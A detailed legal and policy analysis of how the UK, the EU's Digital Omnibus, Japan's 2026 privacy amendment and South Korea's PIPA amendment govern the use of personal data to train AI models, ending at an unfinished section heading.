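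Those who want a narrower definition worry mostly that data will gradually be put to new uses. The GP data went from patient care to pandemic research, then to more than 100 projects, and then to a general model of the nation's health, with plans for uses beyond COVID-19. Everyone involved could describe each step as research, so no step after 2020 led to a new public decision. A commercial developer would have a stronger incentive to take the next step and sell the product. A broad definition combined with the presumption of compatibility means no one has to justify such changes to an outsider.

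The other worry is the lack of independent review. Neither the GDPR nor the British Act generally requires ethics committee approval for work to count as research, although medical research usually needs it under other rules. Chatbot developers have no tradition of ethics review, and few of the people whose posts they use would know whom to ask. If a company decides for itself that its work is research, the first independent opinion may come years later, as it did with I-MED's scans.

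Foresight supports this second worry more clearly than the first. It was a publicly funded university health project that would have met every definition in the table, so narrowing the definition of "research" would not have stopped or improved it. The problem was that the body giving the approvals was also promoting the programme, while the panel that should have judged a "novel" use of data learned of it after the training. If NHS England had sent the project to that panel in 2023, the members could have asked for a narrower purpose, a public notice and a test for memorised records, and the team might have had results to show by now.

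The definition of research matters more for a commercial model, because a company has no NHS platform to confine the model and no data agreement to limit its purpose. Calling the work research would remove duties without supplying the controls that made Foresight relatively safe. It would be reasonable to let companies qualify only if someone independent has approved the particular project and the company publishes enough for others to check the results. Penalising a company later for wrongly calling its work research would do little for people whose records had already been used to build a product on sale.

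The GPs' power to press NHS England, the check that did work, may not last. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026) attributes this power to each practice being the controller of its patients' records and legally responsible for them. Ali, a GP in training, warns of a proposal to shift that control from clinicians to politicians. Ministers, who praised Foresight when it was announced, would then decide whether to share GP data with the next such project.

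## The EU's Digital Omnibus: writing AI training into the GDPR

Meta and the Foresight researchers both had to justify their training under GDPR articles written in 2016 that don't mention AI. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a bill that would amend several digital laws. It would give AI training its own clause in the GDPR, make an exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident, and narrow the definition of personal data.

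The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, spent eleven months rewriting these parts. They rejected the new definition and reduced the AI clause to a remark in the preamble, then restored it as an article on 21 October 2026 with fewer safeguards than the Commission had proposed. Parliament has not yet taken a position, so these changes are not law. The bill's changes to the AI Act passed separately and took effect in July.

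### What the Commission proposed

Article 88c covered any processing "necessary for the interests of the controller in the context of" developing and operating an AI system or model. Such processing "may be pursued for legitimate interests within the meaning of Article 6(1)(f)", the GDPR's existing clause on legitimate interest.

The word "operation" extends the article beyond training to use of the finished system. "AI system" has the same meaning as in the AI Act. That definition covers most software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a credit-scoring program would qualify as well as a chatbot. "May" allows legitimate interest as a legal basis without declaring every use lawful. A developer could not rely on it where another EU or national law explicitly requires consent, or where the interests of the people concerned outweigh the developer's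 own, particularly if those people are children.

The article then listed safeguards. Developers would have to minimise personal data when choosing sources and during training and testing, keep the model from disclosing data it had retained, and inform people better than the GDPR normally requires. They would also have to document the three-step test and give people an unconditional right to object, according to *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025), a guide by the law firm William Fry. Today the right to object is unconditional only for direct marketing.

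The Commission proposed an eleventh exception to the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data, as Article 9(2)(k). Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any they still found in the dataset or the model. If removal took "disproportionate effort", they would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

The third change concerned what counts as personal data. The Commission wanted the GDPR to say that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. This follows the Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on the Banco Popular shareholders. But the Commission added that information would not become personal for its holder "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person, and the Court had held the opposite. Under the Commission's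 wording, a data broker that could not identify the people in coded data could have sold it to a buyer who could, without having any GDPR duties to those people. The proposal would also have let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stops being personal.

### The deletions of spring 2026

Europe's privacy regulators, the EDPB and the EDPS, wrote in a joint opinion on 11 February 2026 that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when coded data stops being personal, because that would let it decide how far the law reaches. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", according to White. The regulators thought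 Article 88c unnecessary, given the EDPB's 2024 opinion.

Governments had reached a similar view of the definition. The first Council draft, dated 20 February, dropped both the redefinition and the Commission's new power. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, welcomed these deletions in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The draft left the AI clause unsettled. The Council's presidency, which rotates between governments every six months and drafts the compromises, had asked the other governments for their views on Article 88c and the exception for sensitive data.

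The second draft, of 15 April, deleted Article 88c. This left existing law in place, and Meta had been training on Europeans' posts under that law for almost a year. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* presented the deletion as final, but five weeks later the third draft contained new language suggesting that AI developers may rely on legitimate interest, according to *AI systems may rely on 'legitimate interest,' EU simplification package draft says* (Tar and Newman, 2026).

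The new language was in a recital, one of the numbered passages in an EU law's preamble, so it would not be binding as an article is. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) points out that most of the Commission's surviving GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. A recital can still help a developer in court, as the AI Act's preamble helped Meta in Cologne.

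By late June the presidency had held seven meetings and produced five drafts, and it asked the governments' ambassadors to approve the result, according to the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). But Germany and seven other governments wanted more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* (2026) by the Czech technology association AAVIT, and the decision was delayed until the autumn.

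### How the clause came back

Ireland took over the Council presidency in July. In September, thirteen organisations, mostly business associations from central and eastern Europe, met in Prague and wrote to the Council. Their letter, IVSZ's *Getting the Digital Omnibus right*, called the removal of Article 88c one of the most consequential departures from the Commission's proposal. They argued that national regulators would interpret a recital in different ways, and that small developers already faced "lengthy, costly, and uncertain assessments". They asked for a binding article, without the Commission's exception for laws that require consent.

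The associations also objected that the draft left the criteria for coded data mostly to EDPB guidance, which is not binding. They also complained that it had brought back a definition of research, but a narrower one than the Commission's, and that it let the EDPB alone list the kinds of project that need an impact assessment, with the Commission merely adopting the EDPB's list. For AI, that last change could matter as much as the legal basis, because whoever writes the list decides which developers must assess their risks before training.

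By 21 September a leaked Irish draft contained the new article, numbered 88bis. The letter may have helped, but several governments wanted the same thing. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, names Poland, Czechia, Sweden and Denmark among those pressing for more changes to the GDPR, and says Germany pressed hardest. The privacy group noyb published a German paper that it said would free AI companies from much of the law.

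Other governments resisted. Spain wanted companies to keep justifying any use of real data and then to anonymise it. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR avoids singling out technologies so that legislators don't have to amend it for each new one. Some governments also wanted a right to object, and the 2 October draft added a reference to Article 21, the GDPR's general rule on objections.

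About a week before that month's first meeting of ambassadors, Germany delayed the agreement again by proposing to exempt certain companies, charities and individuals from the GDPR as "low-risk" processors. Some of its usual allies did not support the idea. The governments adopted their negotiating mandate on 21 October.

Sources disagree on how Germany voted. According to noyb, the Council approved the text "with the support of Germany and other EU powerhouses". But Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported for the German news site netzpolitik.org that Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against it. Rudl is very probably right, because he names the three governments and cites German government sources for some of Germany's reasons. Noyb's phrase repeats almost word for word a sentence in its September article about the leaked draft, a month before the vote.

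They may still be right that Germany favoured the AI clause. Germany's reported objections to the mandate concern cookie banners, the lack of a prior study of their effects, and trade secrets, not AI training. It therefore seems to have voted against the package despite liking its AI clause. Of the three governments that voted no, only Estonia is known to have opposed the clause itself. The three could not have stopped the mandate, since a blocking minority requires at least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population.

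### What Article 88bis adds and what it leaves out

Under Article 88bis, as Cornelißen paraphrases it, developers may rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f) to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system or model. Safeguards and the right to object apply to all such processing, whatever its legal basis. The Commission's list of specific safeguards is gone, as *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by Europe's teaching unions (ETUCE), pointed out when the Irish draft leaked.

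Most of the deleted safeguards have a weaker counterpart elsewhere in the GDPR:

| Safeguard in the Commission's Article 88c | What remains under the Council's mandate |
|---|---|
| Extra weight for children's interests | The same words in Article 6(1)(f) |
| Minimisation when choosing sources and in training and testing | The general minimisation principle, with no mention of sources |
| Protection against a model disclosing data it has retained | General duties of security and appropriate measures |
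| More transparency than usual | The ordinary duty of notice |
| Unconditional right to object | Article 21: the person gives grounds, and the company may refuse for compelling reasons |

Dropping the reference to children changes little in law, although the unions say that the general clause has no safeguards specific to education and that countries interpret it differently. Dropping the unconditional right to object has a much larger effect, especially on someone whose posts a company has scraped. She would have to explain what is special about her situation to a company that may know nothing about her, and the company would decide whether its own reasons were compelling.

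The Commission's proposal would have made it compulsory to accept objections from people who give no reasons, as Meta already does. Under the Council's version, Meta could stop doing this or, if it continued, still count it as an extra safeguard in the balancing test.

The campaign group noyb argues that the references to Article 21 and to Article 24, which obliges companies to take suitable measures to comply with the GDPR, add nothing because both articles apply anyway. This is correct for training based on legitimate interest, since Article 21 already covers processing on that basis and for public tasks. On Cornelißen's reading, the right to object applies whatever the legal basis, so it would also apply to a company that relies on a contract with its users, as OpenAI did in 2023. Few developers now rely on such contracts for training.

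The article would give developers only a modest gain on the legal basis itself, because they can already rely on legitimate interest. It would settle the point for every regulator and court in the EU, which matters most to companies that fear a hostile authority in one country. But companies would still have to make the assessments criticised in the Prague letter. A start-up would have to carry out and document the three-step test. According to Rudl, the governments propose that the Commission study whether the obligations are proportionate for small and medium-sized firms.

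Another change in the mandate would mean regulators are told about fewer data breaches. Companies must now report a breach unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the mandate, they would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The ChatGPT bug of March 2023 might not have met the high-risk threshold.

### A general permission, or the same test as before?

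According to noyb, Article 88bis is a general permission for companies to do "basically anything" with personal data in the context of AI, because the law would automatically assume that their interest overrides people's rights. The permission would cover data that people entered decades ago and data about people who have never been customers of an AI company. *No Relief for Data Protection in AI*, a German legal commentary on the Commission's version, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. It found the practical value of Article 88c limited because a company would still have to assess the data, purpose and risks in each case.

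The wording favours the second reading. Both versions of the article refer to Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing only where the interests or rights of the people concerned do not override the company's interests. A company that relies on Article 6(1)(f) must therefore meet that condition.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations a general permission to use personal data for a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies, without weighing them against anyone else's interests. AI training is not on the list. The EU's governments could have followed this model if they had wanted to remove the balancing test.

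Suppose the gardening company trains a second model on its members' posts to estimate each member's income and sell the estimates to lenders. This processing would almost certainly fail the test in Article 6(1)(f), because no member expected it and the harm could be serious. Article 88bis does not change that result, because it is not a general permission to process personal data for developing and operating AI systems.

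Still, the campaigners are right that the article would make AI training easier to defend. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* warned that a specific rule for AI risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is acceptable, and the teaching unions expect much the same. The Cologne judgment makes this plausible, because if one sentence in a preamble could strengthen Meta's case, an article in the GDPR itself would strengthen it more. The first of the three steps, whether the interest is legitimate, would hardly be worth contesting, and on the third a company could argue that legislators had already recognised the value of its work.

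That argument would probably have the most effect inside companies, because they do the balancing test themselves. A company lawyer who might have hesitated to approve training on an old archive of posts would now have an article of the GDPR to cite, and a regulator would see the lawyer's reasoning only if it asked.

The broad definition of "AI system" adds to the risk. The Court of Justice has ruled that Meta could not base personalised advertising on legitimate interest. Modern advertising systems clearly fit the AI Act's definition, so a platform could present the same processing as the operation of AI. The ruling should still defeat that claim, because users are no more likely to expect the advertising than before. But the platform would have an argument unavailable to a competitor that uses simple fixed rules. The governments that defended technological neutrality had objected to this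 kind of advantage.

The Commission says the Omnibus preserves existing standards of protection. That claim is difficult to check because the Commission chose a fast-track procedure and, according to noyb, did not assess the effect on fundamental rights.

### Removing leftover sensitive data

The exception for sensitive data survived every stage, and it may prove more useful to developers than Article 88bis. Developers who scrape the web currently rely on the Cologne court's doubtful analogy with search engines. The exception would replace that analogy with a written rule, but a stricter one, because developers would have to act without waiting for a complaint.

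The mandate allows sensitive data in a training set only if it is incidental and left over, so a developer could not set out to collect it. The September draft, as IVSZ describes it, required four things in order:

1. The developer takes measures to avoid collecting sensitive data.
2. It identifies any that got through.
3. It erases them without undue delay.
4. If erasure is technically impossible or disproportionate, it protects the data in other ways.

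According to Cornelißen, the last step in the mandate is to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The only reason he mentions for not erasing the data is technical impossibility. He may have shortened the condition, but if the governments did drop disproportionate effort as a reason, developers face a much stricter rule. Erasing a passage from a trained model is rarely impossible, because the developer can delete it from the dataset and train again, but doing so can be very expensive.

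As a hypothetical example, if the gardening company had ten million posts, 2% of them mentioned something sensitive, and its filter caught 99% of those, 2,000 sensitive posts would be left over in the training set. If the filter also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless posts, the company would discard 98,000 of those. The industry associations call this approach "identify-to-avoid" and say that it produces paperwork without helping anyone. They have a point, because a company must examine everybody's posts for signs of illness or religion to find the ones to delete. But without a duty to look, developers who checked less would find less sensitive data and so have less to erase.

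To block its chatbot from mentioning one member's arthritis, the company has to keep a record of her name and condition, which is itself sensitive data. Blocking outputs also fails once other people can run the model themselves, so a developer that knows its model has memorised someone's diagnosis could hardly publish the model and claim to have kept the data from third parties. Applied strictly, the rule would restrict Meta's downloadable Llama models far more than a chatbot that only its owner can run.

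Earlier drafts also excluded personal data in users' prompts from the exception, and the September draft excluded anything people provide to a model once it is in use. If a person uploaded a blood test and asked a chatbot to explain it, the exception would not cover that data, and the operator would need another ground, most obviously the person's explicit consent. The associations object that operators cannot control what users disclose.

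### Coded data passed to others

The governments kept the definition of personal data and dealt with coded data in a separate article. The Council of the EU explained an early version, then numbered Article 29a, in April. Its first paragraph moved existing language on identifiability from the GDPR's preamble into the body of the law, and two others required the EDPB to issue an opinion on pseudonymisation. In June the presidency added a paragraph on what happens when a recipient passes the data on. The provision appears as Article 25a in the October mandate.

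Suppose a hospital replaces the names on its scans with codes and keeps the key. The effect of Article 25a, as Cornelißen describes it, depends on who receives the scans:

| Who handles the scans | Are they personal data for that organisation? |
|---|---|
| The hospital, which has the key | Yes |
| A contractor labelling the scans on the hospital's instructions | Yes, even if it cannot identify anyone |
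| A start-up training its own model, which cannot identify the patients | No |
| An insurer that buys the scans from the start-up and can match them to its claims records | Yes, and the start-up's sale also counts as processing personal data |

The last row reverses the Commission's proposal and brings the text back into line with the Court of Justice. The start-up has no duties to the patients while it trains its model. The contractor has more duties than the start-up, even though it follows the hospital's instructions and the start-up decides for itself how to use the scans.

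Rudl says the definition of personal data is unchanged only on the surface, and sees the new rules as a way to make AI training easier. Cornelißen likewise thinks part of the Commission's idea has returned. Both are right about the effect, but most of it already follows from the Court's ruling, so the governments would be confirming a route that exists today. How much that route allows depends on how carefully a company must check whether it can identify people. The start-up judges for itself whether it can, as I-MED did, and the answer can change after it has trained its model, for example if it buys a clinic that holds named X-rays of the same patients.

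The EDPB would explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation must involve in practice. The industry associations wanted the criteria for both written into the law, so that they would bind regulators as well as companies. Binding criteria would be more predictable, but Parliament and Council would have to amend the GDPR whenever re-identification techniques improved.

### What Parliament may change

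Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about the purpose of the bill. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian social democrat, said at an event held by the consumer organisation BEUC that she would not compromise on data protection and that weakening fundamental rights would not make Europe more competitive. Aura Salla, a Finnish conservative, wants real deregulation. She believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data, according to Ströbele Romero. Salla would also bring European data into trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it. Max Schrems of noyb opposes the bill, arguing that it would mainly benefit the large American firms that have already collected the most data.

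Their joint draft report of June largely kept the GDPR's safeguards for people's rights and for automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members then tabled more than 1,500 amendments. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. Until they agree, developers in the EU must justify their training under the existing Article 6(1)(f), and people who object must rely on the existing Article 21.

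## Japan: AI training counted as making statistics

Japan adopted a clause for AI while the EU's governments were still arguing over one. On 10 July 2026 the Diet, Japan's parliament, amended the Act on the Protection of Personal Information so that companies may collect and share personal data for AI training without consent, provided the training counts as making statistics. The government formally published the amendment on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026. Some accounts wrongly date its passage to April, when the Cabinet submitted the bill.

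### Consent under the old law

Japanese companies must state a purpose for using personal data, tell people about it and keep to it, but unlike European companies they have never needed a legal basis for every use. They need consent mainly for sensitive data, sharing with third parties, new purposes and, as A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026) notes, transfers abroad. A company could often train a model on its own customers' non-sensitive data without asking anyone's permission, if it had announced that purpose.

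Developers had problems when they scraped the web, which brings in sensitive data, or pooled data with others. In June 2023 the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without consent. It told the company to remove any such data it found, or make the data unidentifiable, before building a training set. In *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (渡邉, 2026), a report on the Diet debates, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe sees the same approach in the government's plans for the new exemption.

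A hospital could pass scans to a contractor without consent, but not to a company that wanted them for its own model. It was often unclear which of the two an AI supplier was, according to Legal 500's *Japan*. The amendment settles this by forbidding contractors to use a client's data beyond the job they were hired for. A supplier that wants the data for its own general model now has to rely on the exemption or get consent.

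### What the Act means by "statistical creation"

The exemption covers "statistical creation". *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告* (Watanabe, 2026), an article-by-article account, divides the Act's definition of this term into five requirements. The company must work from a large body of information. It must extract items from it and classify, compare or otherwise analyse them. The result must describe trends or characteristics of the whole. It must not be information about individuals. Finally, the Commission's rules must specify the activity as one with little risk of harming people's rights and interests.

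Making a table of average blood pressure by age group plainly fits the definition of making statistics. The definition does not mention AI, but the government told the Diet that it includes AI development. The reasoning is that a language model learns general patterns from many texts, so its parameters are a kind of summary of them. The Commission's formula is close to circular, because it covers AI development "that can be classified as" statistical creation. Legal 500 expects typical training to qualify, but expects companies to find the conditions harder to meet.

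The government excludes scoring individuals and targeting them with advertising or sales. Watanabe sorts AI projects by asking whether the output "returns to the individual":

| Project | Does the exemption cover it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training a general model on a large body of data | It can |
| Estimating one person's health risk and showing it to them | Needs careful examination |
| Scoring individual job applicants | In principle, no |
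| Inferring a person's politics, medical history or creditworthiness | No, or only at high legal risk |

### The conditions

The exemption has two parts. Under the first, a company may collect sensitive data that is already public, such as a newspaper interview in which someone discusses her illness. Under the second, a company may give personal data to another company or a public body that will use it only to make statistics. The second part covers much more data, because the data need not be public and can include medical records with names on them.

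Instead of getting consent, companies must publish their names and a description of the statistics or model they intend to make before the work starts, and keep the notice up for as long as they handle the data. If one company supplies data to another, the notice must name both, and they must agree in writing that they are relying on the exemption. The recipient may use the data only within the published description and must announce any substantial change in advance.

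The recipient may not pass the data on under the exemption. A company may share public sensitive data it has scraped, but the same limit applies to whoever receives it. A company may transfer data abroad only if the recipient has systems that meet Japanese standards.

The Personal Information Protection Commission is still writing the detailed rules. Its draft outline of 1 October, *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (2026), would require developers to delete data they no longer need and to have systems that keep the data secure and prevent off-purpose use, unlawful sharing and restoration of the original records. A supplier could not hand over high-risk data that the project does not need and that the supplier could remove without technical difficulty. So a hospital sending a spreadsheet would have to delete the column of names, but it might not have to search thousands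 of scanned letters for them.

Developers decide for themselves whether their training qualifies. They don't need a regulator's approval, which South Korea requires, and the government also ruled out third-party audits. But the Japanese rules require a public notice, whereas companies under European law can keep their weighing of interests private. Under the Japanese rules, I-MED would have had to name the AI company before sharing its scans, and patients would not have depended on journalists to find out.

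Someone who dislikes what such a notice says has fewer options than Meta's European users had. Adults can ask a company to stop using their data or erase it, but they normally need a ground, such as a breach of the Act. The amendment removes that requirement for children under 16, with some exceptions.

### A surcharge based on what the company was paid

Until now the Commission could not fine anyone. It could recommend changes, then order them, and a company faced criminal penalties only if it disobeyed the order. The law professor Katsuya Uga, interviewed in BUSINESS LAWYERS's *宇賀克也教授に聞く令和8年個人情報保護法改正* (2026), said the requirements for an order were so strict that the Commission had issued hardly any. It had used its emergency power, which needs no prior recommendation, once in 20 years.

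The amendment makes orders easier to issue and adds a surcharge, a payment the Commission can demand directly. As A&O Shearman sets them out, five conditions must all be met:

1. The company committed one of the listed violations, which include breaking the rules of the statistical exemption.
2. It received money or other consideration for the violation, or for stopping it.
3. It failed to take reasonable care to prevent the violation.
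4. The harm to people's rights and interests is significant.
5. The violation affected more than 1,000 people.

The surcharge corresponds to what the company received and, unlike a GDPR fine, is not linked to turnover. Repeat offenders pay more, and companies that report themselves pay less.

Suppose a clinic chain sells the records of 50,000 patients for ¥30 million to a company that promises to train a diagnostic model. The company instead builds a profile of each patient and sells the profiles to insurers for ¥200 million. The company could have to pay back the ¥200 million. The clinic chain could also lose its ¥30 million, because the government told the Diet that a supplier who simply believes the recipient has not taken reasonable care.

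If the company sold no profiles and used them only to decide which of its own customers to approach, it would still have broken the same rules and intruded on the same patients. But nobody would have paid it for the violation, so the second condition would probably fail and it would owe no surcharge. A developer that trained a model in breach of the published description and gave it away would probably owe nothing either. ChatGPT was free when OpenAI launched it, so there would have been little revenue on which to base such a penalty at first, whereas Italy's regulator could set its fine without showing that OpenAI had earned anything from the breach.

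Paid AI services are harder to assess. If a developer misused some of its training data and then sold subscriptions to the chatbot, somebody has to decide how much of the revenue came from the misused data. Watanabe expects this to be difficult in practice, and the Cabinet has not yet set the method of calculation.

The Commission can still order a developer who sold nothing to stop, to tell the people affected and to publicise the violation, and it can ask a cloud provider to cut off the work. Baker McKenzie notes that an order will no longer need a prior recommendation where harm is imminent. These powers depend on the Commission learning about the violation and acting quickly, and its record gives little reason to expect that. The government also admitted that it would struggle to collect a surcharge from a foreign company with no assets in Japan.

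### Start dates and unfinished rules

Heavier criminal penalties and a new offence of obtaining personal data by fraud, force or similar means take effect on 17 January 2027. The exemption and the surcharge will start together on a date the Cabinet will choose, no later than mid-July 2028 (Watanabe gives the deadline as 16 July, A&O Shearman as 17 July). Developers need consent under the existing rules until then, and the surcharge will not apply to conduct before it starts.

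Much of the substance will be in the regulations and guidelines, where the Commission has to specify which activities are low-risk enough to count as creating statistics, what a notice must contain, how a developer shows that a model no longer relates to individuals, and what "reasonable care" means. The government must review the whole law every three years.

### The objections in the Diet

Opposition members focused on medical records. In the lower house on 12 May, the Centrist Reform Alliance asked whether companies could obtain unpublished medical histories, with names and addresses, without patients' consent. The government said companies could, if they used the records only to create statistics. Members then asked why hospitals should not remove the names first. The minister, a former emergency doctor, agreed that someone studying scans for pancreatic cancer does not need names. But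 the government refused to make removal a general rule, arguing that it would burden hospitals whose records are free text. It relied instead on the condition that the recipient must need the data, which makes it unlawful to hand over names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to delete.

That answer is reasonable for structured databases but weaker for doctors' letters, where names are hardest to remove and the other details reveal the most about the patient.

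Critics also noted that an existing law on medical data lets only certified operators handle patients' records for research and development, while the new exemption lets any business receive them. The government answered that the two laws have different aims and that requiring certification would defeat the purpose of the exemption. The health ministry added that doctors remain bound by confidentiality. Complying with the exemption helps a doctor justify a disclosure but does not guarantee that it was justified, so hospitals may share less than the amendment allows.

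In the upper house, the Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito and a small Okinawan group unsuccessfully proposed excluding sensitive data from the exemption. The Communist Party objected that the surcharge does not cover poor security, the usual cause of leaks. The government replied that security failures range from carelessness to malice and that it would be hard to calculate what a company had gained from them. It called the surcharge a "small start". *ＡＩの人権侵害 規制を* (2026), in the Communist Party's newspaper しんぶん赤旗, reports that a party member wanted legal limits on AI that violates human rights and did not trust companies to restrain themselves.

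The bill passed with the votes of the ruling coalition and two smaller parties, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development* (2026). Both houses attached resolutions, which do not change the text of the Act, asking for firm measures against re-identification. The upper house also asked the Commission to monitor the notices and to prioritize supervising the use of sensitive data.

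### When a model is not like a statistic

An expert witness told the Diet that training a foundation model does not anonymise the data. The government replied that the exemption applies only when the result is no longer information about individuals, and that the risk of re-identification is therefore extremely low.

Most statistical tables don't reveal any one person's data. If a hospital publishes the average blood pressure of 10,000 patients, raising one patient's reading by 100 points would raise the average by only 0.01. Nobody can work out that patient's reading from the average. Tables can reveal a person's data when groups are small. The average for a village's only centenarian is her own reading, so statisticians merge or withhold such groups.

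Training has no built-in equivalent. The extraction experiments on ChatGPT and Llama showed that large models store some passages almost whole. The government has promised to study and encourage techniques such as differential privacy, but the Act does not require them.

Well-known people raise a more basic difficulty. The Commission describes a qualifying model as one whose correspondence with specific individuals has been eliminated, but a chatbot that can say where a prime minister was born contains information about an individual, and its users want it to. Read strictly, the description would exclude every general-purpose chatbot, which cannot be what the government intended. The rules will have to accept some information about some people, perhaps only public figures.

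A model can also reveal something about a person who was never in its training data. For example, a user could give a colleague's messages to a model that has learned only how people with depression tend to write, and ask whether the colleague seems depressed. An insurer does something similar when it applies a mortality table to a customer. Asking, as Watanabe does, whether output returns to the individual would flag this use, but it would also flag a program that reads a patient's X-ray, which is the kind of AI the exemption should help to build. It would be clearer to ask first whether the model reveals anything about the people it was trained on, and to deal with its effects on later patients or customers under the rules for using it.

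The government has left developers some room even on that first question. It told the Diet that a company that took the necessary and reasonable technical measures would not automatically be in breach if some link to individuals survived, for instance through a rare combination of attributes. In practice, the condition that the result must not be information about individuals becomes a duty to make a proper effort. The EDPB, by contrast, asks whether the risk is insignificant for every person in the training data. A Japanese developer might meet its duty, publish the model for download and later learn that it reproduces a few patients' histories. The ban on onward disclosure covers the records the developer received, but it may not cover the model.

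## South Korea: approval by the regulator before training

South Korea, like Japan, is about to let companies train AI on personal data without the consent of the people concerned. A Japanese company will only have to publish a notice before it starts, but a Korean company will need the regulator's approval.

The National Assembly passed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act on 20 August 2026. It allows organisations to develop or improve AI with personal data that they lawfully collected for another purpose, and to use the original records without replacing names with codes. The government promulgated the amendment on 8 September as Act No. 21910, and it takes effect on 9 March 2027, according to 장 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 개인정보 특례 내년 3월 시행…기업들, 데이터 관리체계 손질해야*. The regulator is the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), which is unrelated to the Japanese commission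 of the same name.

### The trial scheme it builds on

Until the amendment takes effect, a Korean company that has collected data with consent or under a contract needs separate consent or another legal basis to use it for anything else, unless it first anonymises or pseudonymises the data. Robot makers say this ruins the data for training. A self-driving system has to learn how people stand and move, and the small signs of what a driver or pedestrian will do next, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI용 데이터 쉽게 활용* (2026). Hyundai Motor's robotics lab told the PIPC's chair, Song Kyung Hee, in May 2026 that its systems often cannot avoid collecting video of people, that prior consent is hard to obtain, and that the shortage of original data makes training inefficient, according to The Asia Business Daily's *How Will Personal Data Be Collected and Protected in Physical AI?*.

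The government has so far handled such cases through a "regulatory sandbox", which frees a company from specified rules while it tests a product, normally for two years and at most for four. The patent attorney Eun-gu Kwon describes three permissions from 2026 in *[AI & LAW] AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026):

- On 6 May the science ministry allowed an AI system for severely injured patients to collect video in trauma rooms without prior consent, because many of the patients are unconscious. The operators must seek consent afterwards and de-identify the footage.
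- On the same day delivery robots received permission to use unaltered video to improve their driving.
- On 30 July a phone scam detector received permission to compare voices on a call with the features of known scammers' voices, inside the user's phone.

A permission covers only the rules it lists. The company must tell users that it has the permission and when it expires. It remains liable for damage, and it can lose the permission if it breaks the conditions or endangers anyone.

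The regulator objected that permissions under this arrangement expire and rest on separate laws for promoting industry, which it believed could not guarantee enough protection. It wanted a legal basis in the general data protection law, under the specialist data protection authority.

The sandbox will probably remain useful, because the amendment covers only the reuse of data that a company already holds lawfully. *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), by the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, warns that new collection and sharing with third parties need separate analysis. The trauma-room project needed permission to film, so the amendment alone would not have been enough. Developers that want to scrape the web also gain little from the amendment, because scraping is new collection.

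### Three requirements, all of them compulsory

Article 28-12, the first of four new articles, sets three requirements, which BKL describes as follows:

1. Developing the AI with anonymised or pseudonymised data would be difficult, given the nature of the data and its relevance to the project.
2. The company has safeguards that meet standards set by presidential decree, such as a secure processing environment or extra measures for cloud computing.
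3. The project's purpose includes promoting the public interest, protecting the interests of the people concerned or of others, or promoting social benefit. In each case the risk of unjustifiably infringing anyone's interests must be manifestly low.

The regulator's English press release, PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), instead puts an "or" between the difficulty of using coded data and the public interest, as if either were enough. On that reading, a company could use named records for any commercial product whenever coded data was difficult to use, and a public-interest project could use them even where coded data would work.

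The Act permits neither. BKL says that a company must meet all three requirements, and Shin & Kim, another Korean law firm, read the committee's version of the bill the same way. Article 28-14 supports this reading because it obliges the PIPC to halt a project if any one requirement is not met, which would make no sense if the requirements were alternatives. The English release is an unofficial translation, and ZDNet Korea's report of the Korean announcement joins the two conditions with "and", as does MLex's *South Korea creates new legal pathway for personal-data use in AI development* (2026). Article 28-12 does contain an "or", but it separates the kinds of purpose within the third requirement.

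A delivery company whose robots film the pavement in order to steer might want to reuse the footage to train a model that predicts when a pedestrian is about to step into the road. It could argue that blurring would hide the glance over the shoulder that the model needs to learn, that the model protects pedestrians, and that nobody will try to identify them. Using the same footage to estimate passers-by's age and income for advertisers should fail the third requirement.

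Most projects are less clear-cut, and requiring a public or social purpose may not exclude many of them. 장 says that convenience or efficient development will not be enough by itself, but the examples of social value that BKL gives its clients include lower social costs, better accessibility and stronger security. Most companies could claim at least one of those for a new product, including a chatbot. So the regulator will have to rely mainly on the condition of a manifestly low risk to screen projects.

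That condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, which allows for applications involving sensitive data and serious risks and requires a special assessment for them. The two are consistent only if the PIPC judges the risk that remains after the safeguards. The reliability of an approval would then depend on how well the PIPC judges those safeguards.

### What the regulator decides in each case

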